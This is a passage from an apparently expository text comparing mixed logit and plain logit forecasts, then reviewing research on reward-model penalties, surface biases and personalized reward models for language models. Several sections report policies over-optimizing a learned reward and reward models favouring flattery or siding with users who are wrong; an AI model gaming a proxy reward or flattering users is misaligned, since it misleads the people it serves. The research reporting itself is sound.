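Choice consistency made up more than 90% of the gain in these six mixtures and in eight others that also used age, sex and income. For the trips, the gain from consistency was larger than the total gain, so the mixtures described single trips worse than the plain logit. The plain logit assigns a typical probability of about 65% to the mode a traveller chose. The mixed logit assigns 74% when it can use the person's earlier trips and 64% when it can't.

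### Why the richer model can forecast worse

A mixture that described people correctly would predict at least as well as a plain logit in a large sample. Hess and van Cranenburgh argue that these mixtures predict worse because they misrepresent why people repeat their choices. Someone who drives to work usually also drives home, whatever they think of buses. In a mixed logit, all such repetition comes from stable tastes, so the model can reproduce it only by changing how widely tastes differ between people. This change improves the fit to sequences of choices but worsens the fit to single trips.

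To measure this loss, they refitted the same mixtures to single choices. For the trips, the mixed logit then beat the plain logit by 115 points. When fitted to sequences, it had scored 243 points lower, which put it 128 behind the plain logit. The standard deviation of people's liking for the bus was 2.7 in the fit to sequences and 0.02 in the fit to single choices. The spread of the cost coefficient, however, was narrower in the fit to sequences. Neither set of estimates is a safe guide to how much people differ, because single choices reveal little about the spread of tastes, and sequences mix tastes with habits and circumstances.

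The next table shows forecasts for travellers whom the researchers had left out of the fitting altogether.

| Model | Fitted to | Average probability of the chosen mode | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | either | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| Mixed logit | sequences | 73.9% | 63.8% |
| Mixed logit | single choices | 78.1% | 65.4% |
| Latent class | sequences | 76.6% | 64.2% |
| Latent class | single choices | 78.7% | 65.6% |
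| Flexible mixed logit | sequences | 76.2% | 64.6% |
| Flexible mixed logit | single choices | 78.8% | 65.9% |

The average probability makes the mixed logit look worse than it is, because it rewards overconfidence. If someone drives on 60% of trips, a correct forecast of 60% gives the chosen mode an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, while a forecast of 100% scores 60%. The typical probability, which comes from averaging logarithms, is highest for forecasts that match the true frequencies. By that measure, the mixed logit trails the plain logit by less than one percentage point. The plain logit's lead is small, but it is still notable because its fit is 986 points worse.

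The number of choices per person affects the result. Hess and van Cranenburgh refitted the models using only each traveller's last two, five, ten or fifteen trips. The mixed logit's usable heterogeneity was positive with up to ten trips and negative with fifteen or more. Sampling noise doesn't explain the loss. In 20 simulated data sets for which the mixed logit was the true model, fitting to sequences caused an average loss of 34 points, compared with 242 for the corresponding real data. The cause is still unknown. In one test, adding the previous choice to the utility function to account for habit increased the loss to 440 points.

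An earlier version of *Flexibility without foresight* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) concluded that the advantages of mixtures do not improve forecasts unless the forecast uses a person's own choices. The revised results favor mixtures slightly more. On the vaccine data, the mixed logit assigned a typical probability of 27.7% to new respondents' choices, compared with 27.2% for the nested logit.

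Extra attributes can also make predictions worse. Adding age, sex and income to the plain logit for trips raised the average probability slightly but cut the typical probability from 64% to 55%. In one of the five splits of the data, a few held-out travellers had profiles that were rare in the fitting data, and the model gave their choices a probability of less than one in a million. A modest penalty on the coefficients would probably have prevented these extreme forecasts, as it did for the analyst who saw ten choices out of ten for A.

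### When the forecaster knows the person

The ranking of the models reverses if the forecast can use a person's earlier choices. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the mode the traveller chose, for travellers whose earlier trips were used to fit the models and for new travellers on their fourth trip.

| Model | Known travellers, past ignored | Past used | New travellers, past ignored | Three trips used |
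|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 77.4% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Latent class | 76.2% | 82.5% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Flexible mixed logit | 75.7% | 85.5% | 74.6% | 80.9% |
| Mixed logit | 73.5% | 85.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% |

The plain logit can't learn from a person's past choices because it has only one set of coefficients. The mixed logit can, and it predicts best when it uses those choices, though it predicts worst without them. Observing a single trip by a new traveller raises the average probability it gives to the option the traveller chooses by 6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models when past choices are ignored. Once a model uses a person's past choices, adding their age, sex and income barely improves its predictions. On the vaccine data, using five earlier choices raised the mixed logit's typical probability for the sixth from 27% to 34%,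 while the nested logit's stayed at 26%.

Shoppers' purchases show the same pattern. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, used the yogurt purchases of 98 people who chose between four brands, and held out the last three purchases of each. One of their models was hierarchical Bayes, a form of mixed logit that estimates every person's coefficients by combining their own choices with the population's. With one attribute, the estimate is approximately

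estimate = (1 − B) × person's own estimate + B × population average

where B = v / (v + s²). Here v is the squared standard error of the person's own estimate and s² is the variance of tastes across people. If the two are equal, the estimate lies halfway between the person and the average. If more purchases cut v to a quarter of s², the pull towards the average falls from 50% to 20%. This is an L2 penalty that draws people towards each other instead of drawing coefficients towards zero.

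Liu and Zhang compared it with TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Its developers trained this neural network in advance on artificial data sets, and it predicts new cases from examples without further fitting. The training gave more weight to data generated by simple rules, so TabPFN is also biased toward simplicity, but it doesn't assume that tastes follow a bell curve.

| Model | Typical probability of the chosen brand | Correct predictions |
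|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 31.6% | 47.6% |
| TabPFN, shoppers not identified | 32.8% | 48.3% |
| Hierarchical Bayes, one bell curve | 48.4% | 74.5% |
| TabPFN, shoppers identified | 52.3% | 77.2% |

Replacing the logit with a neural network barely improved predictions when the shoppers were anonymous. Identifying them raised the share of correct predictions by more than 25 percentage points. Two more flexible hierarchical Bayes models, which allowed for several groups of shoppers, did slightly worse than the one that described the whole population with a single bell curve.

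The comparison between hierarchical Bayes and TabPFN depends on how much data each shopper provides.

| Purchases per shopper | Hierarchical Bayes, typical probability | TabPFN, typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 36.4% | 35.8% |
| 11–20 | 44.2% | 53.5% |
| 21–40 | 64.4% | 73.6% |
| More than 40 | 75.7% | 70.4% |

Liu and Zhang attribute TabPFN's lead in the middle groups to shrinkage, in which a penalty pulls everyone's estimates towards the average and distorts those for unusual shoppers. The evidence for this is weak. Five of the 98 shoppers account for about 91% of TabPFN's overall advantage, and for the median shopper the two models are almost equal. Liu and Zhang also picked the winning version of TabPFN from 37 by its score on the same held-out purchases, which overstates its accuracy. But one would expect such a penalty to cause large errors for a few people and hardly any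 for the rest.

### Earlier tests and real changes

Researchers have long asked whether modelling differences between people improves forecasts. Provencher and Bishop (2004) titled a case study *Does accounting for preference heterogeneity improve the forecasting of a random utility model?* Hess and van Cranenburgh cite a 2010 test by Cherchi and Cirillo, who used simulated data and a six-week travel diary and found that a mixed logit fitted to sequences fit much better than simpler models but did not predict better. Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that a mixed logit predicted worse than a plain logit, which they attributed to overfitting. The example with two types shows that a mixture can fail to improve predictions even without overfitting, since the mixture there has exactly the right parameters.

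*Do Random Coefficients and Alternative Specific Constants Improve Policy Analysis?* (Klaiber and von Haefen, 2016) examines four data sets on outdoor recreation. Adding varying coefficients and a separate constant for each site often improved the fit substantially, but the resulting models predicted the observed choices poorly, even in the data used for fitting.

A harder test is to forecast a change and wait for it to happen. *Forecasting vs. observed outturn* (2009) did this for a new fast ferry between islands, which took passengers from planes and other ferries, using data collected two years before. Of several models, a multinomial logit gave the best forecasts. It was simple in that it had no random coefficients, but it let tastes vary systematically between travellers.

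*An empirical study of predicting car type choice in Sweden* (Habibi, Sundberg and Karlström, 2013) describes a 1979 test that used travel data from before and after the BART railway opened in San Francisco. Models with many variables predicted people's choices more accurately overall than models with a few variables selected from background knowledge.

Habibi and colleagues built plain logit models of new car purchases in Sweden, adding one attribute at a time as long as it improved predictions for the following year. The best attributes to include depended on what they wanted to predict. Attributes chosen by log-likelihood, the standard measure for single choices, predicted the total share of ethanol cars poorly. That share rose from 5% of sales in 2006 to 20% in 2008, and the number of ethanol models on offer rose from 16 to 109.

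### How much data a flexible model needs

Mixtures allow more flexibility in how preferences vary across the population, while neural networks and other machine-learning methods make the utility function itself more flexible or do without one. Whether this improves predictions depends heavily on the amount of data. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2021) tested 105 models on travel surveys from the United States, London and Singapore. The table shows how two of them performed on held-out data.

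| Observations | Plain logit: correct | Rank | Large neural network: correct | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 50th | 51.4% | 57th |
| 10,000 | 55.2% | 67th | 59.4% | 14th |
| 100,000 | 55.8% | 73rd | 62.6% | 5th |

The network has five layers of 200 units each. With 1,000 observations it did slightly worse than the logit, and with 100,000 it did much better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's estimation error, which starts large and falls as the data grow, while the logit's is already small in a modest sample. The ranks are more reliable than the percentages, because the Singapore survey was too small for the largest sample.

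Some of the network's rise may come from overlap between the training and test data. Wang and colleagues drew trips at random, so trips by the same traveller or household could end up in both, especially in the larger samples. A flexible model could then partly identify a household from its combination of characteristics and predict that it would repeat its earlier choices. This unintended gain from choice consistency would disappear for new travellers.

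The benchmark also included logistic regressions with a penalty, and their lead over the plain logit grew with the data. With 1,000 observations, one with an L1 penalty was right 56.6% of the time, almost 4 percentage points more often than the plain logit. With 100,000 observations, one with an L2 penalty was right 62.5% of the time, a lead of nearly 7 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the plain logit may rank low because it lacks regularization, but if the penalty were helping by reducing estimation error, its advantage should have shrunk with more data. More likely, the two kinds of model used the attributes differently, since Wang and colleagues note that analysts often give choice models a sparse specification.

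The mixed logit had the lowest average accuracy of the three choice models in the benchmark, at 52.6%, but this is weak evidence against modelling taste heterogeneity. Wang and colleagues let only the constants vary between people, not the coefficients on time or cost. They also fitted the model only to samples of 1,000, because larger ones took more than ten hours, while the other two models' averages include larger samples. Even so, the mixed logit did better than both on the London data.

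### The same forecasts from different preferences

A simple model can predict as well as a complex one and still represent people less accurately. In the example with two types, the plain logit's forecast for a stranger is exactly right, yet it describes everybody as indifferent when nobody is. An analyst who tests the model on only one held-out choice per stranger will never detect this mistake, however many strangers the test includes.

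The mistake shows up when someone uses the model to value a change. Suppose a supplier withdraws the first option. In a logit, a person who would have chosen it with probability p loses −ln(1 − p) units of utility on average. The people who usually choose it lose 2.30 units and the others lose 0.11, for an average of 1.20. The plain logit estimates the loss as −ln(0.5) = 0.69 for everyone. If a dollar is worth half a unit of utility to each person, as it was to the commuter, the true average loss is $2.41 and the plain logit's estimate is $1.39. The model therefore understates the average loss by 42%, even though it forecasts choices perfectly. It also leaves out the difference between the two groups, since half the people lose $4.61 and the other half lose $0.21.

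If a single utility function predicts the right overall share but people differ in their probability p of choosing an option, it always understates the average loss in utility from withdrawing that option. The loss rises ever more steeply as p approaches 1, so people who depend on the option add more to the average than the indifferent people in the plain logit would.

Holding out several choices by the same person is a better test. It would show that the plain logit predicts people will repeat their choice half the time, when they actually do so 82% of the time. But a good score on sequences doesn't establish why people repeat their choices. A traveller who takes the car every day may love driving, may never have considered the bus, or may live where no bus runs. All three explanations produce the same sequence, but only the first involves a strong preference for cars.

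A model can also leave out a real feature of people's preferences without predicting any worse. Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models*, tested models in which tastes vary from one choice to the next as well as between people. These models took at least seven times as long to fit as a standard mixed logit and did not predict significantly better, even in scenarios where each person's tastes varied a great deal and each person made many choices. Knowing that a person's tastes vary is little help in forecasting if the variation is unpredictable, but it still matters for studying whether people have settled preferences.

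In the vaccine survey, the nested logit and the mixed logit predicted new respondents' choices almost equally well on the ordinary questions, but their predictions differed by 11 percentage points in a new situation. The sixth question, which was the same for everybody, combined long waits for the free vaccines with high fees for the others, at the edge of what the earlier questions had covered. The nested logit predicted that 83% would choose a free vaccine. The mixed logit predicted 72%, which matched the actual share. Yet even on this question, the nested logit gave the chosen option a higher average probability (35.7% against 33.0%), because it assigned such a high probability to the most popular choice. Hess and van Cranenburgh caution that this was a single question and always came last, so tiredness or learning may have affected the answers.

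Held-out accuracy can therefore show that a simple model is good enough to forecast similar choices by similar people, provided the forecaster has the same information about them as in the test. A bus company forecasting how many strangers will board next month may need nothing more. Reward models are usually tested in the same way, scoring each comparison without knowing who made it. A high score is good evidence that the model predicts what a randomly chosen annotator will prefer among responses like those in the test. But the score would be equally high whether the annotators formed two opposed camps on some questions or were all indifferent. It is also no better evidence about responses unlike the tested ones than the five ordinary vaccine questions were about the sixth.

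## Experiments with penalties on language-model reward models

When training moves a language model towards answers unlike those in the comparison data, the learned reward can keep rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. Three penalties proposed since 2024 are meant to prevent it, and each pulls the reward model towards a different target.

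### What each penalty favours

The new last layer of a reward model starts out with random weights. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, argue that training this random layer can damage the features the language model learned before. Their remedy keeps the old last layer as well and trains both:

total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

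In the version that worked best, the second term is small when the model gives the preferred answer a high probability. The hidden states (the network's numerical summaries of a text) therefore have to stay useful for writing text as well as scoring it. This penalty pulls the reward model towards its pretrained starting point.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalize the average reward. Training proceeds in batches, here of 128 comparisons, and the penalty is

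λ × (average reward in the batch)²

In a batch with a single comparison, scores of 3 and 1 average 2 and incur a batch penalty of 4λ, while scores of 1 and −1 incur none. With either pair, the predicted share of people who prefer the first answer is 88%. An L2 penalty on the rewards would also apply to the second pair and shrink the gap between its scores. The batch penalty mainly fixes the level of the rewards, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't determine, and doesn't in itself favour weak preferences.

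Hong, Lee and colleagues instead say that the penalty restrains outliers by pulling each reward back in proportion to its own size. But the derivative of their formula shows that the penalty pulls equally on every answer in the batch, in proportion to the batch average. Any improvement must come indirectly, through the model weights that all the answers share.

The third penalty does favour weak preferences. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, show the reward model N example comparisons next to the answers it has to judge. The model returns a distribution over the probability that people prefer the first answer, and the penalty is the KL divergence of this distribution from a uniform one. They prove that for a single comparison the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of the preferred answer is

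(1 + k) / (2 + k), where k = N / λ

This is the estimate you get by counting k wins for the preferred answer and adding one imaginary win for each side. With one example, the estimate is 92% at λ = 0.1 and 75% at λ = 0.5. Without a penalty, it would approach 100%.

The same algebra applies when annotators disagree. If a share p prefers the first answer, the best prediction is (1 + kp) / (2 + k). With an 80% majority and one example, the prediction is 75% at λ = 0.1 and 65% at λ = 0.5. The penalty moves every preference the same fraction of the way towards an even split, so the majority's choice stays ahead. Showing the model more examples removes this bias, but collecting more comparisons does not, as with any penalty of fixed strength per choice. These results assume that the network can fit each comparison separately. When comparisons share weights, the shrinkage can be as uneven as it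 was for fares and step-free access.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar answers

Hong, Lee and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 51,200 of its judgments about answers from 17 language models. The familiar test used other answers by those models to the same prompts, while the unfamiliar test used new prompts and answers from four other language models. The table shows the share of answer pairs that each reward model ranked the same way as ArmoRM. For the unfamiliar test, the shares are converted from the reported rank correlations.

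| Reward model | Familiar, no penalty | Familiar, penalty | Unfamiliar, no penalty | Unfamiliar, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 81.3% | 81.3% | 75.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 84.2% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 84.8% | 84.9% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 85.0% | 85.4% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

The penalty barely changed accuracy on familiar answers and raised it by at most 1.2 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. In both model families, the larger model gained more. New prompts alone did little harm, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without a penalty still ranked 85% of pairs correctly on new prompts when the answers came from the original 17 language models. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from unfamiliar ways of writing.

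The useful amount of restraint lies between two of the alternatives tested in the same experiment. One divides the gap between two rewards by their combined size, so the model can never predict a preference stronger than 80%. Its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was 3 to 5 points lower than that of the model with no penalty. The other adds terms that drive the rewards further apart, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

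The text-generation loss produced larger gains. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons from a large public collection. They tested the models on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two unfamiliar datasets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and human judgments from the chatbot test MT-Bench.

| Comparisons | Method | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
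|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | No penalty | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 400,000 | Pretrained features frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 40,000 | No penalty | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 40,000 | Pretrained features frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |

On both unfamiliar test sets, the penalized model trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the unpenalized one trained on 400,000. Freezing the pretrained features gave the worst results throughout, so it helps to let the features change while keeping them close to their pretrained state. Yang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which penalizes overconfident predictions, and found no consistent benefit. In these experiments, preserving the pretrained features seems to matter more than how much the penalty shrinks the scores.

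### Quality after the policy is optimized

The gains are clearer when someone optimizes the learned reward. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a language model wrote up to 405 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. A separate reward model, trained on the full collection, supplied the "true" score. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the picked answers averaged a true score of 1.5 with the text-generation loss and 0.5 without any penalty, on a scale that starts from 0. When the researchers instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the learned reward rose in both cases, but the true score rose with the penalty and fell without it.

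Hong, Lee and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. ArmoRM's score stopped improving halfway through training under their unpenalized reward model but kept improving under the penalized one. They then trained a language model with larger reward models and had GPT-4 compare its answers with reference answers, correcting for length. With the penalty, the win rate was 9.0% rather than 8.4%, and the answers were 39% shorter.

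The evidence on the variational penalty is thinner. Hong, Tang and Wang trained a language model on mathematics problems, with no KL penalty on the policy. It solved 53.8% of a standard test with a reward penalty of 0.1 and 50.2% with a penalty of 0.5. It solved 51.4% with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when a program checked the final answers. The ordinary reward model used a different base model and no worked examples, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The scores at the two penalty strengths differ by 18 problems out of 500, which could be chance.

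The experiments of Yang and colleagues and of Hong, Lee and colleagues favour simple reward functions because the stand-in judge is itself a single reward model. The simulated annotators therefore all agree, and any contrary label is an error. Yang and colleagues added such errors deliberately by reversing a quarter of the training labels at random. With the text-generation loss, the true score still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline markedly. But contrary labels from real people can also express a minority's preferences, and under the stand-in judge, ignoring those would count as a success.

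### A flat average that hides a trade

Hong, Lee and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on 8-billion-parameter reward models and reported more than one accuracy figure on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in hard pairs, the right answer has it in easy pairs, and the styles match in normal pairs.

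| Penalty strength | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Without a penalty, the reward model's accuracy is below chance on hard pairs, where style and correctness conflict. The strongest penalty raises accuracy on those pairs by 8 points and lowers it by 6.5 on easy pairs, where style and correctness agree. Overall accuracy stays at 70%, so the penalty's effect is visible only when the two kinds of pairs are scored separately. The trade is probably worthwhile for someone who plans to optimize the reward, since Hong, Lee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the quality of the trained language model tracks accuracy on hard pairs but not on easy ones.

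The penalized model was also less simple in one respect. Hong, Lee and colleagues estimated how many independent directions each model's hidden states effectively occupy. The unpenalized model's hidden states occupied about 23 on its training texts and 34 on RM-Bench, while the penalized model's occupied between 33 and 34 on both. The unpenalized model was a published one, not one retrained for the comparison, so other differences in training may have contributed. The same caveat applies to the first row of the table, but not to the trend across the other three.

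### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Style is one of several surface features that reward models overvalue. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

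Four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. Disagreement varied widely by feature. Models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists almost as much, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, disagreement exceeded 50%. The reward models preferred the flattering version about as often as people did, but still disagreed with them on about 41% of pairs.

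Even a perfect model would show some disagreement on this test. If 60% of people prefer one version of a pair, a majority of three raters will favour that version only 65% of the time, so a model that always predicted the more popular version would still disagree with the recorded majority in 35% of such pairs. The low figure for lists suggests that raters were far from evenly split on that feature, but some of the 40% for the other features is probably noise among raters.

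The high preference rates also need care, because they measure how often a model scores one version higher, not by how much. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that reproduced this figure exactly would put jargon ahead by only 0.18, yet it would score the jargon higher in every pair that differed in nothing else. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in their data. Some of that amplification comes from counting a slight lead as a win. An optimizer also magnifies slight leads. At a KL penalty strength of 0.05, which Hong, Lee and colleagues used, a lead of 0.18 multiplies the odds of the answer with jargon by about 34.

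### The penalty, the data or the starting point

A penalty on the rewards would shrink that lead of 0.18 without changing its sign, so by itself it can neither create nor remove a preference for jargon. It could contribute to one if expert answers tend to contain jargon, because an L2 penalty would then divide the credit for expertise between expertise and jargon, as it did with the refugees' scores and their interaction with the town. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not vary any penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

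They do provide good evidence that the data matter. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate that feature, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. The chatbots, which act as judges without a separate reward layer, had similar biases, so such biases can arise without fitting a penalized Bradley-Terry model.

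The pretrained language model that a reward model starts from also matters. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. Three of the five, from the Skywork family, had the same training but started from different language models. In one test, the user suggests an answer to a factual question. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, and recorded how often it favored the user's answer once one was suggested.

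| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8 billion | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Switching the base model from Qwen to Llama while keeping the training fixed raises wrongful agreement by 7 points, and switching to the much smaller Qwen model raises it by 19. Keeping Llama as the base but switching from Skywork's training to AllenAI's raises it by 27.5 points. The training data and procedure therefore seem to matter more for this bias than the base model does. But each comparison involves only two models, and the question sets differed because each model was tested only on questions it could answer correctly.

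The order reverses for confidence. Fein and colleagues checked whether reward models prefer "confidence: high" after correct answers and lower confidence after wrong ones. The base model made more difference here than the training, with correlations of 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model and 0.27 for AllenAI's, but 0.18 for Skywork's larger Qwen model.

A reward model may also inherit a bias toward a particular writing style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The absolute correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language models. *RewardBench 2* had already found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher. These correlations don't show how much of the bias came from pretraining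 and how much from preference data, since the same model families generated much of that data.

The text-generation loss may have a drawback, because a penalty that keeps a reward model near its starting point will tend to preserve any preferences the pretrained model had, along with its useful features. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't show which of these preferences remained.

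### Corrections that move the error

Developers have tried to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues had each reward model compare a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one, which was either of normal length (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was of normal length but often picked it when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias toward long answers.

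The retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues had a similar side effect. Errors on vagueness and jargon fell, but disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so training against these features made the models favor both less than people do. Scores on a general benchmark did not change, so the benchmark detected neither the original biases nor the new ones.

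Fein and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, by Lamparth and colleagues, for the view that correcting a single feature tends to redirect a bias instead of removing it, because surface features are correlated with quality and with each other. Correcting for length could shift the bias toward overconfidence, because hedging adds words. When Fein and colleagues opened a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. A bias against length can't fully explain this, since DeBERTa favors long answers and also scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones. A test that varied only the length correction would show how much of the overconfidence it causes.

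Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. They average the hidden states of long answers and of short ones, take the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove the component along that direction from each answer's hidden state. This hard constraint simplifies the utility function, because the reward can no longer depend on that direction. Across five reward models, the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 in absolute value, while accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

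How much of the confidence component to remove depended on the model. Removing all of it raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's larger Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. The Llama model's preference for confident answers already contained useful information, which this simplification discarded, although removing half the component did no harm. Fein and colleagues found no amount of removal that reduced agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss.

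### What nobody in these studies measured

To measure how much regularization distorts complex preferences, a researcher would train reward models on the same comparisons with different amounts of weight decay (an L2 penalty on the network's weights), different stopping points or different sizes. They would then report errors separately for annotators with minority views and for attributes that rarely vary in the data. None of the five studies in this section does this. Hong, Lee and colleagues vary the strength of their penalty, and several studies compare models of different sizes, but they report averages over all judgments or errors on common surface features.

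Hong, Tang and Wang come closest. They reversed a share of the example comparisons and checked whether the reward model predicted the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. With 32 examples on a safety dataset, the model's share was off by an average of 26 percentage points for a Bradley-Terry model trained to use examples, 25 for the variational model without its penalty, and 10 for the variational model with the penalty. A penalty towards even splits therefore helped the model reflect a mixture of opposed preferences. But a model can pass this test for a 30% minority by predicting the minority's preference on 30% of the pairs, without representing the disagreement on any of them. The minority preferences also came from reversed labels, not from people who held different views.

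A stronger penalty can make a reward model less accurate for a minority of annotators without changing its average accuracy. Suppose a tenth of annotators hold a minority view, and a stronger penalty lowers accuracy for them from 60% to 51% while raising it for the rest from 75% to 76%. Overall accuracy is 73.5% both before and after the change.

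## Experiments with reward models that differ between users

A reward model can stay accurate for a minority of users if it can give different users different scores. The most direct way is to fit a separate model to each person, but this takes far more answers than people usually give. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on one simulated user's answers alone and needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance. The real volunteers in their study made 30 comparisons each. Researchers therefore limit the ways users' models can differ, so that everyone's answers help fit each model.

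### Shared directions and personal weights

The most common limit is a low-rank reward model. An existing reward model first turns each answer into a long list of numbers, often 4,096 of them. A reward direction is one set of 4,096 weights, which gives every answer a score. The low-rank model learns a few such directions from all users together, and describes each user by how much they care about each one:

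reward for user u = w(u, 1) × score on direction 1 + … + w(u, K) × score on direction K

Suppose that one direction rewards detail and another rewards warmth. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and answer B scores 0 for detail and 1 for warmth. A user with weights of 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they choose A 82% of the time. A user with weights of 0.2 and 2 would choose A only 17% of the time. Real directions have no labels, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers at either end of each one and suggest labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal".

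Fitting a separate linear reward with 4,096 weights for each of 643 users would require 2.6 million weights. A low-rank model with five directions needs 5 × 4,096 weights for the directions and 5 × 643 for the users, or 23,695 in all. Unlike a latent class model, which assigns each user to one type, a low-rank model lets each user combine the directions in any proportion. But it is still a hard constraint, since it can't represent a preference that isn't a combination of its directions.

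*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) shows how much this constraint can reduce the data needed. In its model, a user's weights depend on observed traits such as age and education. The bound on the loss from imperfect learning grows with the square root of the ratio of free parameters to comparisons. With 20 traits and 4,096 features, an unrestricted model has 81,920 parameters, while a model with three directions has about 3 × (20 + 4,096) = 12,348. The smaller model therefore needs less than a sixth of the data for a similar guarantee, provided that three directions are enough. Six directions would require twice as much data as three.

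### The first results and a formatting error

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fit the directions and the weights together, using comparisons labelled with the user who made them. For a new user, they freeze the directions and estimate only that user's weights from a few answers. They chose the number of directions, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. The table gives their published accuracy on new pairs of answers.

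| Data | Known users, one shared model | Known users, LoRe | New users, one shared model | LoRe, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 86.3% | 94.3% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per known user | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per known user | 63.2% | 66.2% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 64.0% | 71.0% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

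A formatting error inflated LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the published code stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they formatted both answers the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model it started from. They report that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the inflated accuracies to this error.

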